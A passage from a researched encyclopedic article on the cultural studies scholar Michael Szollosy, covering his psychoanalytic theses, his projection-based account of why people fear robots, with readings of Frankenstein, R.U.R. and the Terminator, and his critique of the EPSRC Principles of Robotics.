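# Michael Szollosy: Career, Writings and Public Work on Robots and Culture

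## Training in literature and psychoanalysis, and the career at Sheffield

Michael Szollosy is a cultural studies scholar, originally from Canada, who trained in English literature and psychoanalytic theory and later became a research fellow at Sheffield Robotics, a research institute in the north of England. At the institute, where engineers build robots, Szollosy studied the robots in films, novels and newspapers, and how new technologies affect society. *Michael Szollosy*, a short biography on the robotics news site Robohub, describes his subject as robots "in the cultural imagination". His best-known argument, that the monstrous robot is a projection of what people fear in themselves, draws on the psychoanalytic theory he studied well before he began working on robots.

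### Degrees and the McGill thesis

Robohub lists degrees from the University of Toronto and McGill University in Montreal, then a doctorate in English Literature and Psychoanalytic Studies from the University of Sheffield. Psychoanalysis first appealed to Szollosy as an undergraduate because it seemed to offer literary critics the scientific certainty they mostly lack. Szollosy recalled this in the doctoral thesis, *Surviving Our Paradoxes* (2002), which attacks the hope for such certainty.

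Szollosy had begun the attack at McGill, in the master's thesis *La théorie c'est bon, mais ça n'empêche pas d'exister* (1997). The title is a line from D. M. Thomas's novel *The White Hotel*, where a patient tells Freud that theory is all very well but it doesn't stop things from existing. Szollosy wrote the thesis in the English department under Marike Finlay-de Monchy, on the ethical question of when a psychoanalyst's or critic's interpretation of a person starts to do harm. Finlay-de Monchy called this harm "hermeneutic tyranny", in which the interpreter presses a theory on someone until that person stops speaking for themselves and complies with it.

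Szollosy looked for this in fiction, autobiography and Freud's case studies, all of them stories about a doctor treating a patient, and also looked for people holding out against it. Some of the evidence for holding out is grim: Szollosy suggests that cutting oneself, which looks like an attack on the self, can be a way of feeling real again. The proposed alternative to interpretation comes from the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who thought an analyst should give a patient a safe setting in which to play and discover things. (Analysts could still contradict their patients. Szollosy disclaimed the expertise to tell them when.)

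The scanned title page of this thesis reads "December 1991", but the last digit is almost certainly a misread 7, since the copyright line gives 1997 and Szollosy cites a journal volume from 1996.

### What it means to tolerate uncertainty

Szollosy wrote the doctoral thesis *Surviving our paradoxes* at Sheffield, across the Department of English Literature and the Centre for Psychotherapeutic Studies, with Robert M. Young and Sue Vice as supervisors. The title page is dated March 2002, and Robohub also gives 2002 for the PhD, but the university's repository catalogues the thesis as Szollosy (2003). The title adapts a lyric by the Canadian rock band the Tragically Hip, and the phrase also appears in the earlier McGill thesis.

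Szollosy's idea of uncertainty includes missing information, but he is mainly concerned with paradoxes, where the honest answer is "both" or "I don't know" and people choose an either-or answer because it is more comfortable. His model is the work of Melanie Klein, a psychoanalyst of infancy. A baby who is sometimes fed and sometimes left hungry does not at first connect the two experiences. It loves one figure and hates another, and keeps them apart so that the hatred cannot spoil the good one. Klein called this splitting, and the state of mind the paranoid-schizoid position. Later the child has to face the fact that both figures are the same mother, which Klein called the depressive position. Szollosy points out that, despite its name, this position is the more contented of the two, because the child no longer has to defend a false picture. Adults move between the two positions all their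 lives. Tolerating uncertainty means accepting the mixed picture when splitting would be a relief.

Winnicott went further and held that paradox is good for people. The area of play, which Winnicott called the potential space, lies between a child's inner world and the outside world. In it, a toy is both invented by the child and really there, and nobody should force the child to say which. Szollosy places reading in the same space, since a novel belongs wholly to neither author nor reader, and insists that this space is not a compromise or a dialectical synthesis, because in those the stronger side usually wins.

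### The case against Lacan

Klein and Winnicott represent object relations, the branch of psychoanalysis that studies how people relate, in fantasy and in reality, to other people and things. Winnicott belonged to the British Independents, who followed neither Klein nor Anna Freud. When Szollosy was writing, most literary critics who used psychoanalysis drew on the French analyst Jacques Lacan, and Szollosy devotes roughly forty pages of the thesis to arguing that this was a mistake.

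Szollosy argues that Lacan wanted psychoanalysis to be a science, and a science needs something stable to study. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had found this for linguistics by studying only the system of signs and setting aside what individual speakers do with a language, a solution he admitted was imperfect. Lacan then applied that system to the study of people, even though psychoanalysis is supposed to be about the speakers, including their feelings and bodies. Szollosy concludes that Lacan's subject is little more than a position in a network of words, and that such a theory treats people as objects while claiming to explain them.

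Lacan claimed that the unconscious is structured like a language. Szollosy counters with a comparison from François Roustang, a former follower of Lacan. Astronomers can study some celestial bodies only through a telescope, but it doesn't follow that those bodies are like telescopes. This is a good argument against inferring that the unconscious is like a language from the fact that analysts study it through talk. It does not show that Lacan's claim is false, since he might have had other grounds for it.

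The two schools also disagree about what a baby gets from a mirror. For Lacan, the baby sees a complete image and takes it for itself, so the self begins as a mistake and stays alien. Winnicott thinks the mirror is the mother's face, and that a baby who sees its own state reflected there learns that it is alive in a world that responds to it. Szollosy argues that Lacan's view has political consequences. If the self is always an illusion and desire can never be satisfied, then solidarity is an illusion too (a point from the philosopher Nancy Fraser), and to be human is simply to be a consumer who always wants more. Winnicott's account makes the capacity to play, rather than reason or language, the mark of a human subject. Szollosy welcomes this because it includes people whom the older criteria excluded.

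Szollosy reports that Lacan's defenders see him as describing people as a depersonalising culture has made them, not recommending the result. Szollosy replies that Lacan presents the description as a law of infant development, which makes a historical condition look permanent. This reply is fair but limited. Szollosy also says that the thesis is not concerned with whether Lacan's theory is correct, yet complains that Lacan offers few case studies and that research on infants does not support the theory. The chapter mostly establishes that the theory has consequences Szollosy dislikes, which gives someone who accepts those consequences little reason to reject it.

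### Consumer culture and the empty self

Depersonalisation is the feeling of being unreal, empty or like an automaton. Szollosy takes the clinical picture from Winnicott, who thought a baby has to achieve what adults take for granted, which is to hold together as one person, live in its own body, and feel that it and the world are real. If its carers fail it too badly, the baby's mind takes over its care and separates from the body. A "false self" then deals with the world by complying with it. Later analysts described adults who seemed to be stuck in this state. Christopher Bollas wrote of "normotic" patients, abnormally normal people who think of themselves as products among other products. Wilfred Bion described patients who could relate to other people only as they would to inanimate things.

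Szollosy uses brands to connect clinical psychoanalysis with consumer culture. In *No Logo* (2000), Naomi Klein described companies turning from making products to marketing images. People then invest their feelings in a logo, which has a surface and nothing behind it. Szollosy links this to Marx's idea that under capitalism relations between people come to look like relations between things, and to Winnicott's remark about a centre of gravity that moves "from the kernel to the shell". On this view, academic theory makes matters worse, because critics who study only signs and images reduce the self to an image, as marketing departments do with shoes.

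The parallel is suggestive, but nothing in the argument shows that brands made anyone ill, and the evidence that such patients were becoming more common is the impression of the analysts who treated them. Szollosy warned against confusing severe illness with a general cultural malaise, but the abstract contains the stronger claim that capitalism and the Enlightenment "necessitated" depersonalisation.

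### Reading Angela Carter

The second half of the thesis turns to British magic realism, fiction that sets impossible events in a recognisable world. Szollosy discusses Jeanette Winterson, Joanne Harris, John Fowles and even J. K. Rowling ("with many reservations"), but Angela Carter most of all. Szollosy argues that the best of these novels do for readers what Winnicott's potential space does for a child, by keeping both magic and realism without choosing between them. Szollosy concedes that this may hold only for one kind of book, and that Carter distrusted the label "magic realism".

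Carter's *The Infernal Desire Machines of Doctor Hoffman* (1972) gets the fullest treatment. The scientist Hoffman besieges a prosperous, self-satisfied city with machines that turn desires and fantasies into visible things. The dead come back and the streets change shape. The Minister of Determination defends the city with police, reality-testing laboratories and a computer bank meant to give every object one exact name. He also orders all mirrors destroyed because they show alternatives. The narrator, Desiderio, sets out through a region called Nebulous Time, where wishes come true at once, to find Hoffman.

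Szollosy argues that the Minister and Hoffman are both rationalists, though a reader naturally takes their conflict for a war between reason and imagination and may well side with imagination. Desiderio finds Hoffman's castle orderly and sterile, "not the home of unreason at all". Hoffman wants to liberate desire, but he has put it in cages to study it and reduce it to a formula. Desiderio sums up Hoffman's philosophy as "I desire therefore I exist", which is Descartes with one word changed. When the Minister is asked whether Hoffman is God or Satan in a parable about the two, he answers that the roles are interchangeable.

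In Klein's terms, both men are splitting. The Minister keeps the outer world and shuts out fantasy, while Hoffman does the reverse, and nobody can play under either regime. The charms that beggars sell against the hallucinations during the siege support this reading, since they are liable to vanish along with the beggars. On Winnicott's account, a child's comforting toy works because part of it belongs to the real world. The charms are made of the same stuff as the hallucinations, so they comfort nobody. For Szollosy, the novel shows that breaking the rules of a rational order does not free a rebel from it, because the rebel still depends on the rules.

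Carter's later novel *Nights at the Circus* (1984) provides a contrast. Its heroine, Fevvers, is a winged trapeze artist who earns her living from the public's doubt about whether her wings are real. The men who try to own her, one as a magical being and another as a marvel for his collection, want to end that doubt. She begins to lose her glamour in the emptiness of Siberia, where she has no audience to keep wondering about her.

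Szollosy's reading of Hoffman and the Minister as twins is persuasive and well supported by quotations. His suggestion that Carter was targeting Lacan is much weaker. He qualifies it with "perhaps" and supports it partly with *The Sadeian Woman*, which cites Lacan but came out seven years after the novel. He also casts Lacan as the Minister in one passage of the thesis, for mistrusting images, and as Hoffman in another, for making desire the essence of the self. This is consistent if the two characters are the same underneath, but then almost any theorist would fit.

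### Teaching, and the move to robotics

According to Robohub's biography, Szollosy had taught English literature and literary theory for more than a decade, and had designed and taught distance-learning programmes on psychoanalysis and psychotherapy. The biography mentions no courses on robots. When Robohub published it, Szollosy was a research fellow at Sheffield Robotics, with a post in the Department of Psychology. It says Szollosy had lived in England for almost twenty years, which, counting from the McGill thesis, would date the biography to around 2016 or 2017.

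Sheffield Robotics spans the city's two universities and has members from outside engineering, which made a literary scholar less out of place there. In December 2026 the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Robotics Members* page listed a professor of international relations, several sociologists and a specialist in simulated dentistry alongside the engineers. Tony Prescott, the institute's co-founder and former director, took a first degree in psychology before moving into artificial intelligence. According to the University of Sheffield's *Professor Tony Prescott* page, he is Professor of Cognitive Robotics, helped create the animal-like robots Scratchbot, Shrewbot and MiRo-e, and co-founded the annual Living Machines conference on robots modelled on living things. Prescott builds machines partly to answer questions about people, including how a sense of self arises, which Szollosy had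 earlier explored through literature and psychoanalysis.

Szollosy and Prescott were publishing together by 2017. The *Michael Szollosy* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a paper from that year by Szollosy alone on Freud, Frankenstein and the fear of robots, and one with Prescott on ethical principles for robotics. In 2020, Szollosy, Prescott and Daniel Camilleri published a short conference paper on operating different robots from a distance.

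Szollosy's last post on record is Research Fellow in the School of Computer Science, the title still given on the University of Sheffield's *Michael Szollosy* page on 14 November 2025. A June 2024 copy of the university's *Sheffield Robotics Members* list included Szollosy's e-mail address, but the university's list of robotics members of 2 December 2026 does not include Szollosy. The school's list on the university's *Research staff* page of 28 April 2026 does not either. The 2026 lists give no reason for the absence.

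## Why people fear robots: the argument from projection

*Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, a short paper in the journal AI & Society, is the fullest statement of Szollosy's argument about robot monsters. It applies the object relations theory used in Szollosy's doctoral thesis to Terminators and tabloid headlines, and concludes that people who fear robots are, at least in part, afraid of themselves. Szollosy tried out some of the ideas at the Living Machines conference in London in August 2013 and submitted the paper the following April. It appeared online in February 2016 and in print in 2017.

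### Which robots, and which monsters

Szollosy begins with the robots that frighten people, such as the Terminator and the Borg of *Star Trek*, cyborgs who absorb other species into a single collective. People also fear the robots that newspapers say are coming, but probably not the ones in university laboratories or the ones they already use. One headline Szollosy cites compared a prosthetic limb to the Terminator, and another described a robot vacuum cleaner's "attack" on a South Korean woman's hair. Szollosy uses "robot" loosely, to cover cyborgs, AI and remotely operated machines, because they are not distinct in the popular imagination. Such images are much better evidence about the people who enjoy and repeat them than about robots.

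Later research gives this premise some support. In *Representing robots in popular culture*, Sarrica, Natale and Danese (2024) report that much of the public still encounters robots only through mass media, and that journalists often introduce real robots by referring to films. In *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?*, Korać (2024) cites a finding that one in four Americans fears robots without ever having dealt with one.

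The second premise is that monsters express the anxieties of their period. In early Gothic novels, the ghosts of aristocrats haunt ruined castles, safely outside the modern city. In the nineteenth century the monsters move closer. Dracula comes to the city, Frankenstein builds his creature by scientific means, and Mr Hyde comes from within Dr Jekyll. Szollosy places robots at the end of this line of monsters.

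*Frankenstein* (1818) matters most to the argument. Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that an artificial being will turn on its maker. The usual moral drawn from the novel is that scientists shouldn't play God, which Szollosy thinks is true but incomplete. Mary Shelley's subtitle calls Victor Frankenstein a "modern Prometheus", after the Titan who stole fire for humanity. The Romantics admired such figures for defying authority and the mob, but also saw a darker side to them. Szollosy reads the novel as expressing a fear that the scientist's devotion to reason is making him less human, and he thinks it survives today as a fear that "we are becoming the robots".

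This argument fits the scientist well but his creature less well. As *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) points out, Shelley's creature isn't violent from the start. It kills because nobody will accept it and Frankenstein refuses to make it a companion. Szollosy writes that Frankenstein and his descendants "are not guided by hatred or vengeance", which describes the Terminator but not a creature with a grievance. The Terminator therefore descends from the creature less directly than Szollosy suggests.

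### Projection and its containers

Projection means disowning a part of oneself by locating it in someone or something else, called the container. The container can be a person, an object, a symbol or an idea. For example, someone who cannot bear their own violent fantasies may imagine that the violence belongs to the container, and can then think of themselves as good. But the violence now seems to come from outside and to be aimed at them, so the container becomes a persecutor. Szollosy's everyday example is scapegoating, as in racism, where people see the hatred as always belonging to another group and believe they must destroy that group before it attacks.

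In projective identification, as Szollosy uses the term, a person still identifies with the part of themselves they have placed elsewhere. Nationalists put their own resilience into a leader or a symbol, and sharing it binds them together. Szollosy thinks the same process underlies empathy. Melanie Klein, who described projective identification in 1946, saw it as more sinister. In her account, which Jones (2022) quotes in *Projective Anthropomorphism as a Dialogue with Ourselves*, the projected parts possess and control the object that receives them.

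None of this is necessarily an illness. For Szollosy, projection is an ordinary way to manage anxiety, and people learn about the world partly by projecting onto it and testing the result. The paper lists four harms that follow when they project too much or into the wrong container:

- They feel empty or dead inside.
- They feel fragmented, as if in pieces.
- They feel isolated or more persecuted than before, because the container cannot process what they put into it and return it in a useful form.
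- They suffer depersonalisation, the sense of being an automaton that the doctoral thesis had examined.

Szollosy matches the first two symptoms to on-screen images of soulless robots and zombies and of severed limbs that keep moving. The images resemble the symptoms, but that doesn't show that audiences have the symptoms.

The paper's clearest example of projection is Rick Deckard, the bounty hunter in Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). Deckard works alone and kills androids for a living, yet he thinks of the android as "a solitary predator". The narrator adds that Rick "liked to think of them that way; it made his job palatable". The description fits Deckard himself, and the novel gives his motive for projecting it onto his victims. One could object that if Deckard likes to think this because it helps him work, he is half aware of what he is doing, which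 makes it closer to an excuse than to an unconscious process.

The third harm is the subject of an earlier chapter, *Why Are We Afraid of Robots?* (2015), where Szollosy argues that people come to fear robots because robots make unsuitable containers. The idea of a suitable container comes from Wilfred Bion, who thought a mother takes in her baby's distress, makes sense of it and gives it back in a bearable form. A robot gives nothing back. In the later paper, Szollosy links the chapter to what the French analyst André Green called the "dead mother", who is physically present but emotionally unresponsive. On this account, people fear the robot's blankness as well as whatever they project into it. Szollosy also argues in the chapter that people fear something they admire, their own idealisation of reason, science and technology.

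The description of robots as blank fits the Terminator better than it fits some real robots. Jones, following the sociologist Sherry Turkle, notes that Paro, a robot seal made to comfort people, makes eye contact and responds differently to gentle and rough stroking. Paro isn't blank, though it is debatable whether this behaviour counts as an emotional response.

### Reason and violence in one machine

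Robots, unlike vampires and ghosts, are products of science. In Szollosy's account, this makes them good containers for fears about reason's inflexible logic, efficiency and detachment. They also carry older impulses towards violence and domination, and he thinks they frighten people so much because they combine the two.

Szollosy explains the human shape of robot monsters in the same way. Films keep showing two-legged gunmen, although an artificial intelligence that wanted to exterminate humanity would hardly choose them, a point he takes from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. He argues that robot monsters look like people because they are people, with something essential missing.

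Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", fits this description closely. Its robots are biological, and a company grows them in a factory. Old Rossum begins the work because he wants to displace God. His son, an engineer, strips the artificial people of emotion, creativity and desire, which only slow them down. The robots replace human workers, governments use them as soldiers, and eventually they kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The name Rossum comes from the Czech *rozum*, "reason". The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* reproduces Čapek's own account, in which the father stands for nineteenth-century scientific materialism and the son for the modern scientist, who cares about manufacturing rather than proof. Szollosy discusses the play alongside the mechanised killing of the First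 World War and Frederick Winslow Taylor's attempts to make factory work scientific.

When Alquist asks the robots why they killed everybody, one tells him to read history: "You have to conquer and murder if you want to be people!" Szollosy rightly takes this as a sign that robots are versions of what people fear they themselves are. But projection is supposed to hide this from the person doing it, and here a character announces it to the whole theatre. The play is strong evidence that Čapek thought modern work and war were dehumanising people, but much weaker evidence that his audience was disowning its own violence. Szollosy could reply that the artist sees the projection while the audience performs it, but he would need evidence about audiences to support that.

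### The essay for general readers

In January 2021, a hundred years after *R.U.R.* opened in Prague, Szollosy repeated the argument without most of the psychoanalysis in *Robots were dreamt up 100 years ago*, an essay for The Conversation. The Independent ran it as *Why haven't our fears of robots changed in a hundred years?*, and Engineers Ireland reprinted it in full.

Szollosy finds five lasting fears in the play: that robots will take people's jobs, that they will take over the world, that they will destroy humanity, that monotonous work will take away whatever makes people human, and that logic will make killing more efficient. The play's cast has also lasted, with a mad scientist behind the robot and a ruthless corporation behind the scientist, like Cyberdyne in the *Terminator* films. Szollosy thinks that audiences keep some affection for the scientist, who at least wanted to help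 humanity, and that the corporation is the real villain.

The essay also describes a large change. Čapek's audience had recently watched the Bolsheviks take power, and could see the robots as workers overthrowing their masters. Szollosy writes that the robot now stands for the system that workers once hoped to overthrow. It is the bogeyman who will take your job if you refuse a zero-hours contract. This is the most interesting idea in the essay, but it fits poorly with the claim that the fears have stayed the same, because the same plot may now frighten workers rather than their masters.

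### Is projection needed to explain the fear?

Szollosy bases his case on interpreting novels, films and headlines, not on data about the people who consume them. The psychology behind it is also contested. Jones reports the view of Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who compared Freud's theories with experimental findings in 1998 and distinguished two kinds of projection. In their view, there is good evidence that people simply assume others share their own traits, but little empirical support for Freud's kind, in which people see a bad trait in others *in order to avoid* seeing it in themselves.

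Szollosy's argument needs the kind of projection in which people disown their own traits and attribute them to something else, but a simpler kind, in which people assume that other minds resemble theirs, might explain most of the fear. Humans are the only highly intelligent agents anyone has met, so someone who imagines another will naturally give it human ambitions, including violent ones, without disowning anything. The imagined robot would still be a portrait of humanity, but this account would remove the self-deception that the paper uses to explain why the robot seems to persecute people.

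Szollosy also lists several rival psychoanalytic explanations: a fear of death, of dissolving into a collective, of the unresponsive "dead mother", of the father, or of the son who returns to destroy his parent. Other explanations come from outside psychoanalysis. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* suggests a Christian tradition in which people who imitate God are punished, along with Europe's experience of the industrial revolution. Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?* stresses a robot's form and the observer's experience. Near-human robots unnerve people, while cuddly animal ones please them, and unease fades with familiarity, as it did with the telephone.

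Korać looked for the source of the fear in nine films, from *The Invisible Boy* (1957) to *Ex Machina* (2015), and found four recurring ideas: humans become redundant, robots are morally indifferent, robots abuse people emotionally, and people lose control of their own minds and bodies. Korać traces all four to a fear of not being recognised as a human being of moral worth. This is close to Szollosy's unsuitable container, since in both cases the horror is that the other party doesn't respond to you as a person, but Korać's explanation doesn't depend on hidden violence in the viewer.

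Szollosy says the projection account "is not exclusive" and incorporates many of the alternative explanations. This is reasonable, since a fear can have several causes, but it means readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the fear is due to projection.

### HAL, and the robots people like

HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has a voice and a camera eye but no human body. Szollosy includes HAL among the monsters, though the paper explains their human shape by projection. HAL is not the only exception. Korać identifies the supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy* as a forerunner, and Skynet, which sends the Terminator, is a defence network. Projection can still explain HAL, who is calm, logical and lethal, but if it can explain monsters with or without human bodies, their human shape is not evidence for it.

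A simpler explanation for robots' humanlike bodies is that actors have to play them. In the film *Robot and Frank*, for instance, the robot was a shell with an actor inside. This doesn't explain every case, though. Jones observes that articles on workplace automation also come with pictures of humanoid robots, which need no actor. Projection is one possible explanation for this broader habit of giving robots human form.

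*Global AI Ethics* (2019) contrasts American fears of killer robots with attitudes in Japan, where people may think first of Mighty Atom (Astro Boy), a beloved manga character. The Japanese case limits Szollosy's argument more than it refutes it, because he ties the robot monster to a particular history that runs through European Romanticism and industry. Even in Japan, friendly fiction doesn't determine how people treat real machines, since most families remain unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

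Szollosy agrees that people project good qualities too. In a footnote to the paper, Szollosy suggests that transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, may be idealising robots in this way, but leaves the subject for another study. Szollosy contributed two chapters to the Oxford University Press handbook *Living Machines* (2018), one on living machines in the cultural imagination. In the other, the introduction to the section "Perspectives", Szollosy urges people who build such machines to confront the public's "unrealistic aspirations" as well as its anxieties.

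Including positive projection makes the account fairer but harder to test. In this theory, a hateful robot represents people's disowned violence, a cold one their disowned rationality, and a kind one their idealised hopes, so it is hard to think of a fictional robot that would count against it.

### Whether the fears are justified

A fear may be correct even if it comes from projection. A person who projects their own aggression onto a neighbour may still live next door to a violent man. The 2016 paper describes the public's fears as "genuine or naïve", denies that its argument is technophobic or anti-science, and calls for more *ambivalence* about robots, which means seeing the good and the bad together, as in Klein's depressive position. Szollosy also sees hopeful signs, such as the second *Terminator* film, where Arnold Schwarzenegger's robot protects the hero.

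The newspaper essay is less careful. It says robots "certainly won't" decide to wipe out humanity, because this will never be part of their programming and because they won't suffer from the anxiety and irrational hatred behind genocide. Neither reason is good enough. Developers now train many AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can behave in ways that nobody programmed. And a machine can do harm without hating anyone, like the Terminator, which Szollosy describes as working by pure calculation. The essay adds that real robots are nowhere near comprehending a drive to dominate. Today's language models can explain such drives at length, though that doesn't mean they have them.

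The premise that people mostly fear imaginary robots also looks weaker than it did. The paper cites growing evidence that attitudes were improving, but Grundke, Stein and Appel (2024), in *Mind-Reading Machines*, point to a multi-wave international study that found them worsening. According to Progressive Charlestown's *Slide in robo enthusiasm* (2019), scepticism in Europe grew between 2012 and 2017. People were fairly positive about robots in the abstract but more critical of specific robots they seemed likely to encounter soon. One would expect the opposite if they mainly feared imaginary robots like the Terminator.

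Recent worries often concern software that already exists. In *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Tlili (2025) cites a 2025 study in China in which students were learning about AI mostly out of "guilt or shame". This is anxiety about oneself, but it concerns falling behind and involves no disowned violence. Tlili also discusses facial recognition systems, which make more errors with women and people of colour and have led to unjust outcomes. Someone who fears being misidentified by one of these is worried about a real system, not one from a film. In a Michigan Public (2025) report, an interviewee named Jordan predicts that programmers will write bots that code better than they do and eventually "write us out of existence", and compares this with Čapek's play. The comparison uses an old story to describe a worry about a real technology. Szollosy's premise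 still holds for armies of killer androids, but not for much of what people now fear from AI.

### How others have used the argument

A master's thesis from Aalborg University, *Artificial Intelligence Through the (Red) Looking Glass* (2020), applies Szollosy's account to *2001*, *Ex Machina* and *Bicentennial Man*. It agrees that part of the fear comes from projecting human violence onto machines, but concludes that robots also unsettle people by reminding them that they will die, one of the rival explanations Szollosy had listed and set aside. *Why We Still Fear Robots*, a reply to Szollosy's essay on the blog flyingpenguin, picks out the debt to *Frankenstein* as the essay's most important point and traces the novel to Mary Wollstonecraft's philosophy.

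Other scholars have reached similar conclusions without citing Szollosy. Tlili draws on monster theory, the study of how monsters reflect the societies that invent them, to argue that fear of AI is fear of the self, but gives equal weight to AI as an object of hope. Jones argues that people unconsciously expect robots to be humanlike because myths and stories about artificial people express existential anxieties and desires. Jones sees this as closer to the way people reveal themselves when asked to draw a person than to a Freudian defence. This version keeps Szollosy's interest in what robots reveal about people but drops the Freudian defence, the part of his argument with the least evidence.

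DeFalco's *Reading Robots* (2025) poses the most serious challenge to this argument, though it doesn't address Szollosy directly. Szollosy insists in the newspaper essay that the robots of nightmares "have no relation" to real ones, but DeFalco shows that engineers have been borrowing from fiction for decades. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh traces a lifelong interest in robots to seeing *Star Wars*, and Hanson Robotics' Sophia, with her human face and exposed machinery at the back of her head, repeats the design of Ava in *Ex Machina*. Filmmakers also borrow from engineers, as with the robot in *Robot and Frank*, which is based on Honda's ASIMO. DeFalco also takes up the literary critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick's complaint about "paranoid reading", in which a critic exposes the violence hidden in a text and stops there. Szollosy doesn't quite stop there, because the paper offers its analysis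 to designers as a guide to how the public might receive their machines. DeFalco wants designers to go further and study the stories their designs already repeat, including stories about servants and slaves.

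## Robot ethics: the critique of the EPSRC Principles, and advice on talking to the public

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to a retreat on robotics. Fourteen of them wrote the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, five rules and seven "high-level messages" that went online in 2011. Szollosy, who was not among them, argued in 2017 that they had started from the wrong idea of what a human being is.

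### The five rules and their purpose

Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, give each rule in a semi-legal version and a looser one. In plain words:

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible for what robots do, and should design and run them to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
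3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured things, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The EPSRC Principles are rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The group thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws mistakenly addressed the robots, as if they were people.

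The Principles were also meant to reassure the public. Bryson (2016), who helped write them, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that officials feared the British would reject robotics as they had rejected genetically modified (GM) food. The academics worried more about people's eagerness to identify with machines, which might let a company or government pass off a robot as the responsible party. The high-level messages mostly reflect the officials' worry. In them, roboticists promise to contact journalists who print errors, and warn one another against ending up like GM scientists, whose statements to the press no longer have any effect.

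### The critique of humanism

In *EPSRC Principles of Robotics: defending an obsolete human(ism)?* (2017), Szollosy argues that the principles failed to last because of their humanism, the assumption that there is a fixed, self-contained human being whom technology merely serves.

Szollosy argues that rules for protecting people depend on some picture of what people are, and thinks the EPSRC Principles rest on an outdated one. The first objection is that human beings never existed in "such an overly-simplistic form". This fits the doctoral thesis, where Szollosy followed Winnicott in holding that a self takes shape through other people and things. The second is that, if such humans do exist, new technologies and new ways of imagining social relations will soon make them extinct. Szollosy concludes that any principles for robotics must be based on a more flexible conception of the human and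 recognise that human beings are "plural and contingent", meaning that there is no single model of a human being and that what people are depends on circumstances that can change.

The complaint about the past is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. It also weakens the other complaint, because if people have always changed along with their tools, robots are continuing an old process rather than ending a species. Szollosy's explanation of the failure is harder to accept, since voluntary rules that nobody enforces would have been hard to make work whatever their writers believed about human nature.

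Szollosy soon applied the same critique to proposals, backed by a European Parliament committee in January 2017, that included a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots. *Robots, AI, and the question of ‘e-persons’* (Szollosy, 2017) describes a conference panel in Sheffield that July, where Szollosy argued that the proposals relied on old and inaccurate ideas of both robots and humans, from *Frankenstein* to Asimov. On this view, legislators were using robots as a proxy for an unspoken debate about what it means to be human, and were making the public's fears worse. Szollosy thus found much the same fault in the EPSRC Principles, which insist that robots are tools, and in the European proposals, which raised the possibility of making some of them persons. The two may share an assumption about humans, but a criticism that applies to opposite policies gives little help in choosing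 between them.

### What would change in rule 3

Under rule 3, a powered artificial leg is a product and the person who walks on it is a user. Commenting on the rule, Boden and colleagues compare protecting a robot with protecting a house or car, and add that human safety always comes before the safety of machines. Under the rule, a vandal who smashes the leg has damaged property, and if the manufacturer stops updating its software, the wearer has a consumer complaint.

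If Szollosy is right, the leg is part of how its wearer moves and understands their own body. Smashing it would then be closer to an injury, and the manufacturer may have a duty to keep it working for as long as the wearer depends on it. "Human safety before machine safety" would no longer be a clear instruction, because harming the machine harms the human. The core requirement of rule 3, that the leg must be safe and secure, would still apply. Almost nothing would change for a factory arm or a robot vacuum cleaner.

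(The Principles leave it unclear whether an artificial leg is a robot at all. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, a legal commentary, criticises them for lacking a clear but flexible definition.)

Szollosy's paper offers no rules that a regulator could apply. An inspector couldn't decide whether to approve a care robot just by knowing that humans are plural and contingent, though that knowledge might affect whom the inspector consults and what sort of body a safety test assumes. Szollosy ended the talk on e-persons with "concrete recommendations", but the published account of the panel doesn't list them.

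### Bryson's defence

Bryson treats the Principles as policy and judges them by their purpose, which was to show that responsibility for a robot is no different from responsibility for any other manufactured object. If you find an empty car crashed into your house, you can trace its owner through the number plate, and Bryson wants robots to be traceable in the same way. This argument works as a reply to Szollosy, although Bryson didn't intend it as one, because a court can decide who pays for the damage without deciding what a self is. It is convincing for rules 2 and 5 but less so for rule 4, which depends on a view of how people respond to machines.

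Bryson also argues that policies should be hard to change, and that only a policy with at least as much investment from government and experts should replace the Principles. This is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where the group calls the rules a "living document" meant to inform debate. Bryson is frank about the compromises. Most of those present had pacifist sympathies, but armies were already using robots as weapons, and the group decided that opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence.

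### Boddington on safety in a hospital

Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, applies the rules to a hospital ward. Elderly patients often become dehydrated, partly because they struggle to reach their drinks. Suppose a robot helps them without ever spilling anything or scalding anyone. The patients drink more, so some wet the bed and staff fit catheters. Catheters can lead to incontinence that rarely goes away, and those patients may then need specialist accommodation. Others fall on the way to the toilet. A robot that meets any ordinary standard of product safety may therefore still make the ward less safe.

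Boddington sees a similar difficulty in rule 2. If humans are responsible and robots aren't, replacing a care assistant with a robot moves the assistant's responsibilities to somebody else, or loses them. What used to count as a carer's negligence may come to look like trouble operating a machine. Boddington therefore wants makers to test robots where people will use them, to work out responsibilities with users, and to respect local norms such as the health service's standards of person-centred care.

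Like Szollosy, Boddington thinks the rules take too little account of the settings in which people live and work. But Boddington reaches this conclusion without a theory of what a human is, and gives advice that a hospital could act on.

### Prescott on whether robots are just tools

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, criticises the other half of the picture, the robot. Prescott agrees that most current robots are little more than tools, but objects that the authors slide from what robots are now to what they must always be. Prescott then separates what robots are from how people see them. The Principles cover only the case where robots are tools and people see them as tools unless a deceptive design misleads them. Prescott describes three others:

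- Robots are tools, but people treat them as more. Owners have mourned their Sony Aibo robot dogs, for example.
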